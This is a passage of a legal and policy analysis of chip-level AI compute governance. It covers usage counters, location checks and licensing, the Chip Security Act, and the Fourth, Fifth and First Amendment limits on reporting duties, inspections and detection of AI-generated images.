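| Mechanism | Location | Quantity of compute | Type of work | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Timed location check** | Within about 30 km at best | No | No | No |
| **Signed usage counter** | No | Yes, chip by chip | Partly, if it counts several things | No |
| **Offline licence** | No | The amount the owner asks for | No | No |
| **Remote attestation** | No | No | Only which approved software is running | No, unless that software tests the data |
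| **Record or limit of linked chips** | No | A ceiling, from the number linked | A hint | No |
| **Fleet Intelligence** | Roughly, by timing | Approximately, from the chips' workload | Often | No |
| **Weight snapshots with inspection** | No | Yes, for each declared run | Yes | Hashes on the chip, plus tests of the stored data and weights |

To enforce a limit of 10^26 operations, a regulator would need usage counters, a record of which chips worked together, and attestation that the counting software was genuine. Together these would show when a company trained a model, how long each run lasted and roughly how large the model was, but not what it had learned.

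Shavit's scheme might reveal content to inspectors mainly through weight snapshots. Shavit intended inspectors to test the data and weights without seeing them. If nobody finds a reliable way to do that, inspectors would have to look at the material itself or give up this part of the scheme.

### Which hardware is covered

Nearly all these proposals concern the chips in data centres, which in 2023 made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced, according to figures that O'Gara and colleagues cite. Shavit deliberately left out consumer graphics cards and wrote that policing people's personal computers would be "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". Such proposals would therefore not affect the person who makes illegal images on a home card. Snapshots of training also would not stop anyone from copying a finished model and running it at home, even if its developer had trained it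 illegally.

Chips already sold are the largest gap. Software updates can add functions only if the chip has the necessary security hardware. Fleet Intelligence runs on three generations of NVIDIA data-centre chips, Hopper (which includes the H100), Blackwell and Vera Rubin, according to Converge Digest (2026). But it can verify a chip's integrity cryptographically only on the two newer generations, according to daily.dev's summary of NVIDIA's announcement. Tamper-proof counters would require new chips, and every year without them adds millions of chips that cannot report their use reliably. A company with enough older chips could train a large model on them, though it would use more power.

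### Tampering, false reports and control of the keys

Designers of secure chips usually try to protect the owner from outsiders, but when a chip reports its own use, the likely attacker is the owner, who has the chip in hand and plenty of time. Shavit accepted that the owner could defeat a chip's protections, but expected most attacks to leave physical damage that an inspector would find. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* likewise recommends hardware that shows signs of tampering, like the equipment used in nuclear inspections, over tamper-proof hardware. In both cases, a chip's reports would be reliable only if inspectors could sometimes examine the chip in person.

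A mechanism can also flag honest owners by mistake. If one location check in a thousand failed because of network congestion, daily checks on 100,000 chips would produce about 100 false alarms a day. If a licensing system failed, it could stop lawfully used computers, including a hospital's.

The most serious objection is that whoever controls the keys could misuse them. A chipmaker that signs the firmware for every chip could change what all the chips record, and a government could order it to do so. A thief who stole a licensing key could issue forged licences. NVIDIA says that its location software contains no "kill switch", Wccftech reported, but a licensing scheme would include one by design. O'Gara and colleagues suggest requiring several parties, possibly from different countries, to issue licences jointly. That would make abuse by one government harder, but the parties could still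 agree to monitor more than they had promised, a fear also raised about Apple's list of abuse images.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, the proposal closest to becoming American law, is about smuggling rather than what chips compute. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting NVIDIA chips to Chinese buyers.

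The committee's text would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad that lets officials verify whether someone has illegally diverted them. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the mechanism need not be electronic, because periodic audits at the customer's site would also qualify. An earlier version, the U.S. House's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), also listed certifications by American companies that they still had their chips, and timed checks through landmark servers. Because the department would choose the mechanism, the act might not require any chip to report anything. Rehman, who writes as a layperson, also objects that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced, and advance notice would give a smuggler time to bring chips back. Shavit's scheme avoids this by choosing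 chips at random.

In March the Semiconductor Industry Association publicly called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said staff at NVIDIA, a member of the association, had told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). NVIDIA did not comment, but its neocloud announcement two weeks later supports Foster's account, at least for software location checks.

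The act's supporters are trying to pass it as part of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed and that congressional leaders expected to release the final text within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act will probably become law, but by 5 December neither chamber had voted on the combined text.

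The committee's version applies only to chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. A chip that NVIDIA sells to a company in Ohio would not need a reporting mechanism as long as it stayed there, whatever the company trained on it.

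## Could owners be required to report their computing or admit inspectors?

The Chip Security Act would not apply to chips that stay in the United States. Congress could require owners of those chips to report how they use them, admit inspectors, or keep a reporting device running. Federal and state agencies already impose similar rules on banks, truckers and fishing crews, and lawsuits over those rules show what a law on AI hardware could constitutionally require.

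### Inspections without suspicion

In 1975 a federal workplace-safety inspector asked to look around an electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho. Nobody had complained about the firm. Its owner, Bill Barlow, refused because the inspector had no warrant, although the statute did not require one. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the Supreme Court sided with Barlow because the statute let field officials decide whom to search and when.

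The warrant the Court required is much easier to get than a criminal one. An agency doesn't have to suspect a violation if it can show a magistrate that it chose the business under a general enforcement plan based on neutral criteria. A plan that picked data centres at random, or in order of their electricity use, would probably qualify, and so would Shavit's proposal to check randomly chosen chips.

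Inspectors can get similar warrants for homes. *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967) let housing inspectors get a warrant based on the condition of a whole area, without evidence about any one apartment. But the Court stressed that the public had long accepted such inspections and that they did not aim to discover crime. Inspections of home computers have no such history, and a search for illegal images would aim to discover crime.

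For a closely regulated industry, the government may need no warrant at all. Joseph Burger ran a junkyard in Brooklyn, where police arrived in 1982 and asked for his licence and his list of cars and parts. He had neither. The officers checked serial numbers in the yard and found stolen vehicles. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld the state law that allowed the inspection and set three conditions for such laws:

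1. **Interest:** the government has a substantial interest behind the regulatory scheme.
2. **Necessity:** the scheme needs inspections without warrants in order to work.
3. **Limits:** the statute makes inspections certain and regular enough to substitute for a warrant, which means telling owners what to expect and limiting officers' discretion.

Burger argued that the law was really a tool for catching thieves. The Court answered that a state may attack the same problem through both regulation and criminal law. So a regulator who found evidence of a crime during a proper AI inspection could probably pass it to prosecutors.

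The U.S. Supreme Court's *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) made such laws harder to defend. Los Angeles required hotels to record each guest's name, address, car, room and method of payment, keep the records for 90 days, and show them to any police officer on demand. Police could arrest an owner who refused, and the penalty was up to six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. The Court voted 5–4 to strike down the duty to show the records on demand because owners had no opportunity for precompliance review, in which a neutral decision-maker considers the demand before the owner faces a penalty.

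Justice Sotomayor's opinion gave governments an easy way to fix this. An officer could fill in a simple subpoena on the spot, without probable cause, and a hotel that objected could ask a judge, even one employed by an agency, to cancel it. An officer who suspected that the owner would alter the register in the meantime could guard it. The hotels had not challenged the duty to keep the register, and the Court left that duty in place.

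A similar law could require AI companies to keep logs of large training runs and produce them under subpoena. Los Angeles had objected that advance warning would let hotels falsify their records, and Justice Sotomayor replied that an official can get a warrant without telling the owner. The objection is somewhat stronger for computer logs, which a company could rewrite in minutes from another building even if officers were guarding the server room. A counter that cryptographically signs its totals would make such changes easier to detect.

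### Could AI data centres be "closely regulated"?

The Supreme Court has recognised only four closely regulated industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. It has added none since 1987, and in *Patel* it refused to add hotels. The law professor Rory Little wrote in *An "opportunity for precompliance review" is constitutionally required* that the decision appeared to narrow the doctrine.

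A cloud data centre looks more like a hotel than a mine, because it rents space to strangers, most of whom do nothing wrong. Sotomayor accepted that criminals use hotels, but wrote that they can use practically any commercial premises, and that hotels are not "intrinsically dangerous". She also dismissed the hotels' licences, taxes and hygiene rules as the kind of regulation that nearly every business faces. Google filed a brief supporting the hotels.

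The government would answer that junkyards aren't dangerous either. The Court added them to the list of closely regulated industries because they were the main market for stolen cars and parts, and large clusters are likewise the main place where anybody could train a dangerous frontier model. The industry also doesn't have to be old. In the mining case, *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the Court said that a test based only on the age of the regulation would exempt new and hazardous industries such as nuclear power.

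Lower courts disagree about whether an industry has to be dangerous. The Fifth, Sixth and Seventh Circuits treat danger as only one factor, while the Eighth seems to require it. The Fifth Circuit weighs four factors, and AI data centres would do poorly on most of them today:

- **A history of warrantless searches:** there is none.
- **Extensive regulation:** the California and New York laws require disclosure and registration, but no approval before training.
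- **Similar schemes in other states:** Illinois has one, but most states do not.
- **Danger to the public if nobody regulates the industry:** this is the government's best argument, although it fits a few developers of the largest models much better than it fits data centres in general.

How broadly a court defines the industry could decide the case. The Fifth Circuit refused to treat charter boats as part of commercial fishing, and by that reasoning a data center that hosts bank records and video would not count as part of frontier AI. A statute limited to companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations would have a better chance of being upheld, especially if it also required a licence and regular inspections. After some years of such regulation, a court might accept that companies entered the business expecting to be inspected. Companies that built their clusters before the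 statute could argue that they did not.

Even then, the government would have to show that it needed inspections without warrants. A run above 10^26 operations would probably keep a very large site busy for months, so officials would have plenty of time to ask a magistrate for a warrant. The government therefore has little to gain from establishing closely regulated status. It could do nearly everything an inspector would want with subpoenas for the logs and administrative warrants for the buildings.

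### Reports to the government

A duty to file reports is easier to defend than a power to inspect. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Supreme Court held that an agency may require reports from companies if it has authority over the subject, the demand is reasonably definite, and the information is relevant.

*California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974) applied this approach to the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, the law behind the bank records in Mitch Miller's case. The act's regulations made banks keep copies of customers' checks and report cash transactions above $10,000. Bankers, depositors and the American Civil Liberties Union sued. Justice William Rehnquist held that keeping a record is not a search, because the government learns nothing until it asks for the record through legal process. He also upheld the reporting rules against the banks' own objections, because the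 banks were parties to the transactions and the demands were reasonable. The depositors could not challenge the domestic reports because none of them claimed to have made a transaction large enough to be reported.

Justices Lewis Powell and Harry Blackmun joined Rehnquist, who needed their votes for a majority. Powell, writing for both, warned that significantly extending the reporting rules would raise difficult constitutional questions, because a person's finances can reveal a great deal about their activities and beliefs.

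In March 2025, the Treasury ordered check cashers and money transmitters in 30 zip codes near the Mexican border to report cash transactions above $200. Federal judges in Texas and California blocked the order for businesses that had sued, largely on administrative-law grounds. A less sweeping law, the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, requires companies to tell the Treasury who owns them. The Eleventh Circuit held in December 2025 that the act does not violate the Fourth Amendment on its face. By then the Treasury had exempted American companies from reporting.

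A law that made companies report every training run above 10^26 operations, with its dates, location and total compute, would resemble the rule the Court upheld in *Shultz*, because it would require a few large firms to report a few specific facts. If Congress lowered the threshold to 10^20, the law would cover anyone who ran a top home graphics card nonstop for about twelve days, and Powell's warning would apply.

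A reporting law can also fail if it forces people to incriminate themselves. In *Haynes v. United States* (1968), the government prosecuted Miles Haynes for having an unregistered firearm, under a law that applied mainly to people who had obtained their weapons illegally. The Court held that the Fifth Amendment's privilege against self-incrimination was a complete defence. A home user could make the same argument against a duty to report illegal images or an unlicensed training job. Corporations do not have this privilege, so a company's reports could be used as evidence against it.

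### Surveys of miners and data centres

An agency with the power to demand information can still be blocked in court if it skips public comment. In January 2024 the U.S. Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Energy Department's statistical agency, used an emergency procedure to announce a compulsory survey without the usual comment period. The survey covered electricity use by cryptocurrency miners, companies that run warehouses of computers to earn digital coins. A miner, Riot Platforms, and a trade group, the Texas Blockchain Council, sued in February, arguing that no emergency justified the shortcut under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which governs federal requests for information. A federal judge in Waco, Texas, temporarily halted the survey within days. The EIA then agreed to abandon it, destroy the answers it had received and start again with public comment.

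The case wasn't decided on Fourth Amendment grounds, and it didn't limit what the agency could request through the ordinary process. The agency has since been more careful with data centres. In March, EIA (2026) announced three voluntary pilot surveys of 196 companies in Texas, Washington State and the area around Washington, DC. Each company was to describe at least one data centre, including its electricity consumption, cooling systems and servers.

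The agency plans to make the survey compulsory. Its administrator, Tristan Abbey, told two senators that the mandatory version would follow the pilots and go through public comment, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (2026). The pilots were due to finish by 30 September. The Paperwork Reduction Act normally requires comment periods of 60 and then 30 days, so a process that began then could not end before 29 December. Unless the agency started earlier, the survey could not have become mandatory by 5 December 2026.

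Some advocates want a survey of data centres' electricity use, from which an AI regulator could also learn a good deal. Maksimov, in *Information Is Power*, urges Congress to make data centres report their electricity use separately for training and inference. The purpose is to help grid operators plan for the sudden swings in demand that training causes. Of thirteen large data centre operators in a 2024 study that Maksimov cites, only Google disclosed how much electricity its AI hardware used.

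Such reports would in effect list where large training runs happen. If the EIA passed them to an enforcement agency, companies could object that the government had collected them for one purpose and used them for another. Judge Kanne's warning in *Naperville* about police access to smart-meter data would support this objection, though less strongly than it would support a household's.

### Devices that report for the owner

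Three federal appeals courts have ruled on laws that made people carry a device that recorded their work. Each device did roughly what a reporting chip would do, though none of the cases involved a computer chip.

| Rule | What the device records | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic logs for truckers | Time, engine hours, miles and location to within about a mile, when the engine starts, when the driver's status changes and hourly while driving | The Seventh Circuit upheld the rule in 2016 |
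| Trackers on charter boats | Position at least once an hour, day and night, with few exceptions | The Fifth Circuit set the rule aside in 2023 |
| Trackers on lobster boats | Position every minute at sea and every six hours in dock | The First Circuit upheld the rule in 2025 |

In *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Ass'n v. United States Department of Transportation* (2016), the Seventh Circuit upheld a rule, affecting about 3.5 million drivers, that required electronic logs of truckers' hours. Federal law has limited those hours since 1935 to prevent accidents, and drivers had long falsified their paper logs. In 2012 Congress ordered the Department of Transportation to require electronic logs and to consider drivers' privacy. The court found it unnecessary to decide whether the device itself carried out a search. It held that trucking was pervasively regulated and that letting officials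 read the logs at the roadside or in an audit was reasonable. The same court had thrown out an earlier version of the rule in 2011 because the agency had not dealt with the risk that employers would use the devices to harass drivers.

The truckers also argued that the word "automatically" in the statute required devices that needed no human input. The judges replied that this would mean constant video or bodily monitoring of drivers, which they called "breathtakingly invasive", and that Congress would not have ordered it through one vague word. An agency that wanted chips to report their work would likewise need a clear statute. The Supreme Court declined to hear the truckers' appeal in June 2017 (Holland & Knight, 2017).

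In *Mexican Gulf Fishing Company v. United States Department of Commerce* (2023), the Fifth Circuit set aside a rule that made owners of charter boats, which take small groups fishing or sightseeing, install trackers. It did so mainly because the fisheries statute did not authorise the rule. The owners already had to declare each trip and report their catch, and the government could not identify any false reports. The device cost $3,000 plus $40 to $75 a month, so the first-year cost would have been 13 to 15% of a typical owner's net income of about $26,000. Charter boats accounted for about 0.2% of the Gulf's annual fishing. The agency had also ignored comments that raised the Fourth Amendment.

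Two of the three judges added that the tracking very likely violated the Fourth Amendment, since it covered owners' personal trips too and charter fishing was not closely regulated. They did not decide that question, so the case is better authority on what an agency must prove than on the Constitution.

Frank Thompson, a Maine lobsterman, had a harder case. His state required a tracker on every boat with a federal lobster permit, to protect endangered whales from fishing lines and to improve data on lobster stocks. The tracker ran even during personal trips. According to Courthouse News, it could also record sound, though Maine denied using that feature.

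The First Circuit upheld the boat-tracking rule under *Burger* in *Thompson v. Wilson* (2025). Thompson proposed less intrusive methods, such as tracking boats only in federal waters or taking fewer readings. The court answered that the necessity condition concerns whether the scheme needs warrantless searches, not whether the government has chosen the least intrusive method. The constant tracking satisfied the third condition because the device gave officials no discretion and recorded only time and position. The court did not apply *Carpenter* because it viewed that case as one about criminal investigation.

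The ruling depended heavily on concessions. Maine had conceded that the tracking was a search, and the lobstermen had conceded that theirs was a closely regulated industry. The court refused to let Thompson withdraw the second concession on appeal. The Maine Department of Marine Resources (2026) stressed these concessions when it asked the Supreme Court not to take the case. The justices turned Thompson down on 5 October, according to ABC News' *Supreme Court declines to hear case of a lobster fisherman* (2026), leaving about 1,200 Maine lobstermen subject to tracking. Their refusal sets no precedent. They also did not send the case back for the First Circuit to consider *Chatrie*, decided three months earlier.

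The libertarian Cato Institute's *Thompson v. Wilson* argues that any agency could now impose continuous tracking on a closely regulated industry. That is a fair reading of the court's reasoning, but AI companies would dispute that they belong to such an industry, and the government would probably lose if it relied on this case alone.

The trucking case is a better model for a chip mandate. A chip that stored an hourly total of its operations for an auditor to read would record even less than a truck's log does, because it would show neither the kind of work nor anyone's movements. Companies would object that AI has nothing like trucking's eighty years of federal supervision, so a careful statute would let them contest an audit before any penalty. The cost of the mandate would hardly matter to a firm that buys thousands of chips. The charter-boat ruling would be more of an obstacle if companies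 already had to report their runs, because the government would need evidence that some of the reports were false.

A device that sent NVIDIA's full set of readings to the government every second would be much closer to a constant search, and the government would have to explain why a total was not enough.

### Inspectors under a treaty

Foreign inspectors might enter American data centres under an international agreement on AI. The United States has accepted similar inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, which provides for routine visits to civilian plants that handle certain chemicals. It also provides for "challenge" inspections, which one country can demand when it suspects another of cheating.

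A treaty cannot override the Fourth Amendment, so Congress included a warrant requirement in the 1998 act that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention. American officials must first ask for the owner's consent, which the owner may refuse for any reason or none. If the owner refuses, officials can ask a judge for a warrant. They need an administrative warrant of the kind in *Barlow's* for a routine inspection, and a criminal warrant, with probable cause and a specific description of the place, for a challenge inspection. The convention lets a country take account of its constitutional duties on searches and property when it grants access.

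The routine procedure would transfer easily to declared AI data centres. Challenge inspections would be harder, because they would need a criminal warrant, which requires evidence of a crime. Congress made private possession of chemical weapons a crime in the same 1998 act, and it would also have to make training above the treaty's limit a crime. Even then, officials would need more than a satellite picture to get a warrant. The United States could therefore be unable to admit inspectors to the sites that other countries most suspected.

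### New chips and old graphics cards

Suppose Congress required every new data-centre chip to contain a usage counter, and also required NVIDIA to use a software update to add one to home graphics cards already in use. Owners could raise two property arguments against each rule, and both are much stronger for the home cards.

The first is that the government would be physically intruding on their belongings, as it did with the GPS tracker in *Jones*. A forced update changes something the owner already has in order to get information from it, whereas the buyer of a new chip gets the counter as part of the purchase. The *Jones* majority distinguished *Karo* on this basis, writing that James Karo had accepted the can of ether "beeper and all". NVIDIA would install the software, but as the government's agent, because a law would compel it to.

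Officials would reply that code sent over the internet makes no physical contact with the card, and the *Jones* majority did say that transmitting electronic signals without a trespass should fall under the *Katz* test. But an update rewrites the card's stored instructions, which is a more lasting interference than some that courts have counted as searches. In a 2019 case from Saginaw, Michigan, the Sixth Circuit held that a parking officer searched a car by chalking its tyre, and two years later it held that the administrative-search exception did not excuse the practice. The Ninth Circuit allowed tyre chalking in 2022, so the law on small intrusions for regulatory purposes is unsettled.

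Winning this argument may matter less to a home user than to a company. A law that put reporting counters in new consumer cards would avoid the trespass, but under *Karo*, monitoring them inside a home would still need a warrant or an exception.

The second argument rests on the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. *Loretto v. Teleprompter Manhattan CATV Corp.* (1982) concerned a New York law that made landlords accept a cable company's wires and boxes on their buildings, usually for a single payment of $1. The Supreme Court held that a permanent physical occupation is a taking, however small. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court gave personal property, such as a raisin crop, the same protection against physical takings as land.

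The owner of a home computer could compare the update to the cable boxes in *Loretto*, since it would permanently occupy part of the card's memory and the software would belong to NVIDIA. A data-centre operator would find that comparison much harder to make, because a counter that the operator owns as part of the chip looks more like the smoke detectors and mailboxes that *Loretto* said a state may require landlords to provide. Routine inspections also seldom amount to takings. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Court held that California had taken farmers' property by giving union organisers access to it, but said that the government may generally make reasonable health and safety inspections a condition of a licence.

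Requiring reports or inspections could amount to a taking of a company's trade secrets. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) held that trade secrets can be property. Monsanto could claim compensation for pesticide data that it had submitted for registration while the law promised confidentiality, but not for data submitted when it knew that the government might use or disclose them. An AI statute that specified in advance who would see a company's training records would therefore face fewer claims than one that promised confidentiality if the government later broke that promise. The chemical-weapons act lets companies sue the United States if inspectors take their property or disclose their confidential information.

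If a takings claim succeeds, the government usually has to pay the owner but can continue the programme. The payment for a few megabytes of memory would be tiny, though larger if the update slowed the card or blocked lawful work. Millions of owners might have small claims, but few would find them worth bringing.

Enforcement would be the bigger problem for the home update. An owner could keep the card offline and never install the update, and someone making illegal images would have good reason to do so. If Congress made it an offence to use an old version, police would have to search the computer to prove it, which would ordinarily require a warrant.

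## Does free speech protect private AI use or limit reporting duties?

Police can get a criminal warrant only for evidence of a crime, and a legislature cannot validly criminalise what the Constitution protects. The First Amendment therefore restricts what a detection programme may look for, even if its methods satisfy the Fourth. Once a court strikes down a criminal law, magistrates can no longer issue warrants for violations of it, though evidence that officers gathered before the ruling may still be admissible under the good-faith exception. In August 2026 a federal appeals court made a ruling of this kind about images that a man had allegedly generated on his own laptop.

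### Obscene images on a home computer

The Seventh Circuit's *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) began with a report from Meta, which owns Instagram. In October 2023 Meta told NCMEC, the clearing house for child abuse reports, that a user had sent a minor what looked like AI-generated abuse images. The user had written that he made them by typing prompts into Stable Diffusion, an image generator that people can download and run themselves. Investigators linked the account to Steven Anderegg, a software engineer, and searched his home and devices under a warrant. They found him because the account had sent the images over a monitored service, not because they detected the image generation itself.

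Prosecutors used a 2003 statute that bans obscene images of minors whether or not the minor exists. They charged Anderegg with producing such images, distributing them, transferring them to a child under 16, and possessing them. The government conceded that the images showed no actual child. The trial judge dismissed only the possession charge, and on 25 August 2026 a three-judge appeals panel unanimously agreed.

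Sexual material is legally obscene if it appeals to prurient interest by community standards, is patently offensive, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. The First Amendment generally doesn't protect obscene material, but in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) the Supreme Court held that a state could not punish Robert Stanley merely for having three reels of obscene film that police found in his house.

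*Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) later let states punish people for possessing sexual images of real children, even at home, because the laws aimed to protect the children rather than control viewers' thoughts. *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) struck down a federal ban on images that only appeared to show minors, including images that were not obscene, because no child had been harmed in making them. Neither precedent directly covered Anderegg's images, which were obscene but showed no real child.

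The government argued that *Stanley* did not apply because the images were linked to interstate commerce: Anderegg had downloaded Stable Diffusion from the internet, and his computer had crossed state lines. Judge John Lee answered that Stanley's films had almost certainly crossed state lines too. The government also argued that *Stanley* covered only obscene material about adults, but Lee found that the decision had depended on where the films were, not on what they showed.

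The government then offered four reasons for overriding the right:

- Offenders could use the images to groom children.
- The images could make abuse seem normal to people who viewed them.
- A ban would shrink the market for images of real children.
- Realistic fakes would make it harder to prove that any image showed a real child.

The Supreme Court had rejected all four arguments in 2002. It had left room for the government to prove a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" between such images and abuse, but Lee wrote that the government had only repeated its old arguments. He looked at some of the research himself and found it inconclusive.

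The ruling is hard to fault as an application of precedent, which is all an appeals court may do, but the precedents themselves are more open to question. The fourth reason is much stronger now than it was in 2002, when computers could not easily make an image that passed for a photograph. Lee wrote a separate opinion, joined by Judge Joshua Kolar, asking the Supreme Court for guidance. He quoted Justice Clarence Thomas's warning in 2002 that technology might one day prevent prosecutors from proving that any image was real, and added that some experts think it already does. According to the text in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), he also noted, though the government had not argued it, that researchers had found hundreds of real abuse images in a major data set used to train image generators, so demand for AI-made images might increase demand for real ones.

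That argument could bring the case closer to *Osborne*, but a court would need evidence that developers seek out such images for training. Finding them in a data set collected in bulk from the web doesn't prove that. The child-protection group PACT makes a similar argument in *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally* and wants the Supreme Court to revisit its 2002 decision. So does Calvert (2026), a scholar who doesn't advocate wider censorship. *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* treats *Anderegg* as a reason for the Court to clarify the law. The ordinary deadline for asking the Court to do so was 23 November 2026. A justice can extend that by up to 60 days, and a timely request for rehearing in the Seventh Circuit would restart the filing period.

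### What police may still look for

*Anderegg* binds federal courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, and it covers only possession at home. The other three charges in the case remain. The Supreme Court has held more than once that the right to keep obscene material at home does not include a right to buy, import or transport it.

For a home user who never shares anything, generating an image and possessing it are nearly the same act, yet prosecutors in Wisconsin could charge that person with producing the image but not with possessing it. The defendant could reasonably reply that, as Lee pointed out, the cases that narrowed *Stanley* all involved moving material from place to place, and that an image made and stored on a home computer has not moved. The appeal did not raise this question, and Anderegg's case would be a poor test of it because the government says he sent his images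 to a child.

So police can still get a warrant to search for evidence of production, even in the Seventh Circuit. They can get a warrant to search for images of real children everywhere, and realistic fakes may make that easier. A magistrate needs only a fair probability that a picture shows a real child, and a picture that looks like a photograph may well be enough. A company's report that describes the picture as computer-generated, as Meta's did, would weaken the case for a warrant.

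The ruling is a greater obstacle to automatic detection. The dog-sniff argument from *Caballes* applies only to detection that reveals nothing but contraband. In the three states that *Anderegg* covers, the federal government cannot treat an obscene AI image that depicts no real child as contraband while it stays at home. A mandatory program that reported such images from home computers would therefore report some that the owner may lawfully keep. The program would also have to identify obscenity, which depends on community standards and on whether the work has serious value. A jury usually decides this after seeing the whole work.

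### Is training or running a model speech?

Other kinds of private AI use have a less settled claim to protection. The argument about computer code goes back to the 1990s, when the US government treated strong encryption software as something like a weapon and required a licence to export it, which included posting it on the internet.

Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student in mathematics, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit sided with him, reasoning that programmers use source code to express ideas as mathematicians use equations. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its encryption rules. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs for a course. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First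 Amendment covered his code, and compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians can. It added that judges could consider what the code does when weighing the government's reasons for regulating it.

The second half of *Junger* has mattered more than the first. In 2001 the Second Circuit accepted that a program for breaking the copy protection on DVDs was speech, but still upheld an order against posting the program because the law targeted what it did.

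In February 2026, the Third Circuit held in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* that the First Amendment does not cover "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use". Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files that let a 3D printer make a working pistol with no serial number. It had challenged a New Jersey law that makes it a crime to distribute such files to residents who are not licensed gun manufacturers. The court dismissed the suit because the company had not explained which of its files expressed anything. It refused a rehearing in April (Knapp 2026, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). In August, Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment protects code that communicates something even without further proof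 that the code is expressive.

A model's weights would have a weak claim to protection under the Third Circuit's test. They are billions of numbers that nobody reads, and their main use is to make a computer do something. The short program that trains the model has a stronger claim, because researchers read and discuss such programs. But a developer could argue that the weights, unlike a file for printing a pistol, exist to produce language.

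Courts have begun to consider whether the First Amendment protects language produced with AI. People who use AI to make their own statements are plainly speakers. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive AI-made election videos after a satirist, Christopher Kohls, sued. Protection for text that a chatbot composes is less clear. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued a chatbot company over her son's suicide, and the company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's replies. Judge Anne Conway was "not prepared" to hold at that early stage that the replies were speech, though she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. Justice Amy Coney Barrett had raised a similar doubt in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), asking whether a person makes an expressive choice when a platform's owners let an AI tool decide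 which posts to remove.

The home user's better argument is the right to receive speech. *Stanley* relied on a right to receive information and ideas, which does not depend on whether the software counts as a speaker. A law forbidding adults to ask a chatbot on their own computers about communism, or about how poisons work, would restrict what they may read, so a court would probably apply strict scrutiny.

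A limit on the size of a training run doesn't depend on what the model will express. Courts usually judge laws of that kind by the test from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), under which the government must have an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and must burden expression no more than that interest requires. A safety limit on compute would probably pass. In January 2025, the Supreme Court assumed that a law forcing the sale of TikTok burdened speech but unanimously upheld it on national security grounds.

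Developers' best precedent against a size limit may be *Minneapolis Star & Tribune Co. v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that publications used. The tax applied only above $100,000 worth a year, so a handful of large newspapers paid nearly all of it. The Court held that it placed a special burden on the press and singled out a few of its members. Compute is an input to AI models much as paper and ink are inputs to newspapers, and a threshold of 10^26 operations would burden only a few developers. But Minnesota wanted revenue, which it could have raised with an ordinary sales tax. A government that wanted to regulate only the largest models for safety could explain why it had left out the small ones. That defence would fail if the government instead banned training on particular political texts.

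### Facts and judgements in required reports

The First Amendment also limits what the government can make people say, and a duty to report computing makes a company say something. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, set out three tests that a court might use:

1. **Strict scrutiny.** This is the starting point for laws that dictate what someone must say. The law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive.
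2. **Intermediate scrutiny.** Courts apply this test, from the *Central Hudson* case, to commercial speech such as advertising. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and require no more than necessary.
3. ***Zauderer* review.** This lenient test applies to purely factual and uncontroversial commercial disclosures. They need only be reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome.

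The lenient test comes from a 1985 Supreme Court case about an Ohio lawyer's newspaper advertisement. Philip Zauderer promised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but did not mention that they might owe court costs. The Court let the state require him to disclose those possible costs.

Lu applies *Zauderer* to cloud providers. A report of when a training run took place, how many chips it used and the customer's name would be factual and uncontroversial. Providers already collect this information, so reporting it would add little burden, and courts would very probably accept national security as a substantial interest. A provider could object that customers will evade the rule by splitting their runs, but the test is so lenient that a court would probably leave that judgement to the government.

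Lu expects a different result if providers must decide whether a model could help someone with malicious activity, as the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have required. The provider would have to guess what the model is for, decide what counts as malicious, and predict what the model can do. Two providers could honestly disagree about the same job.

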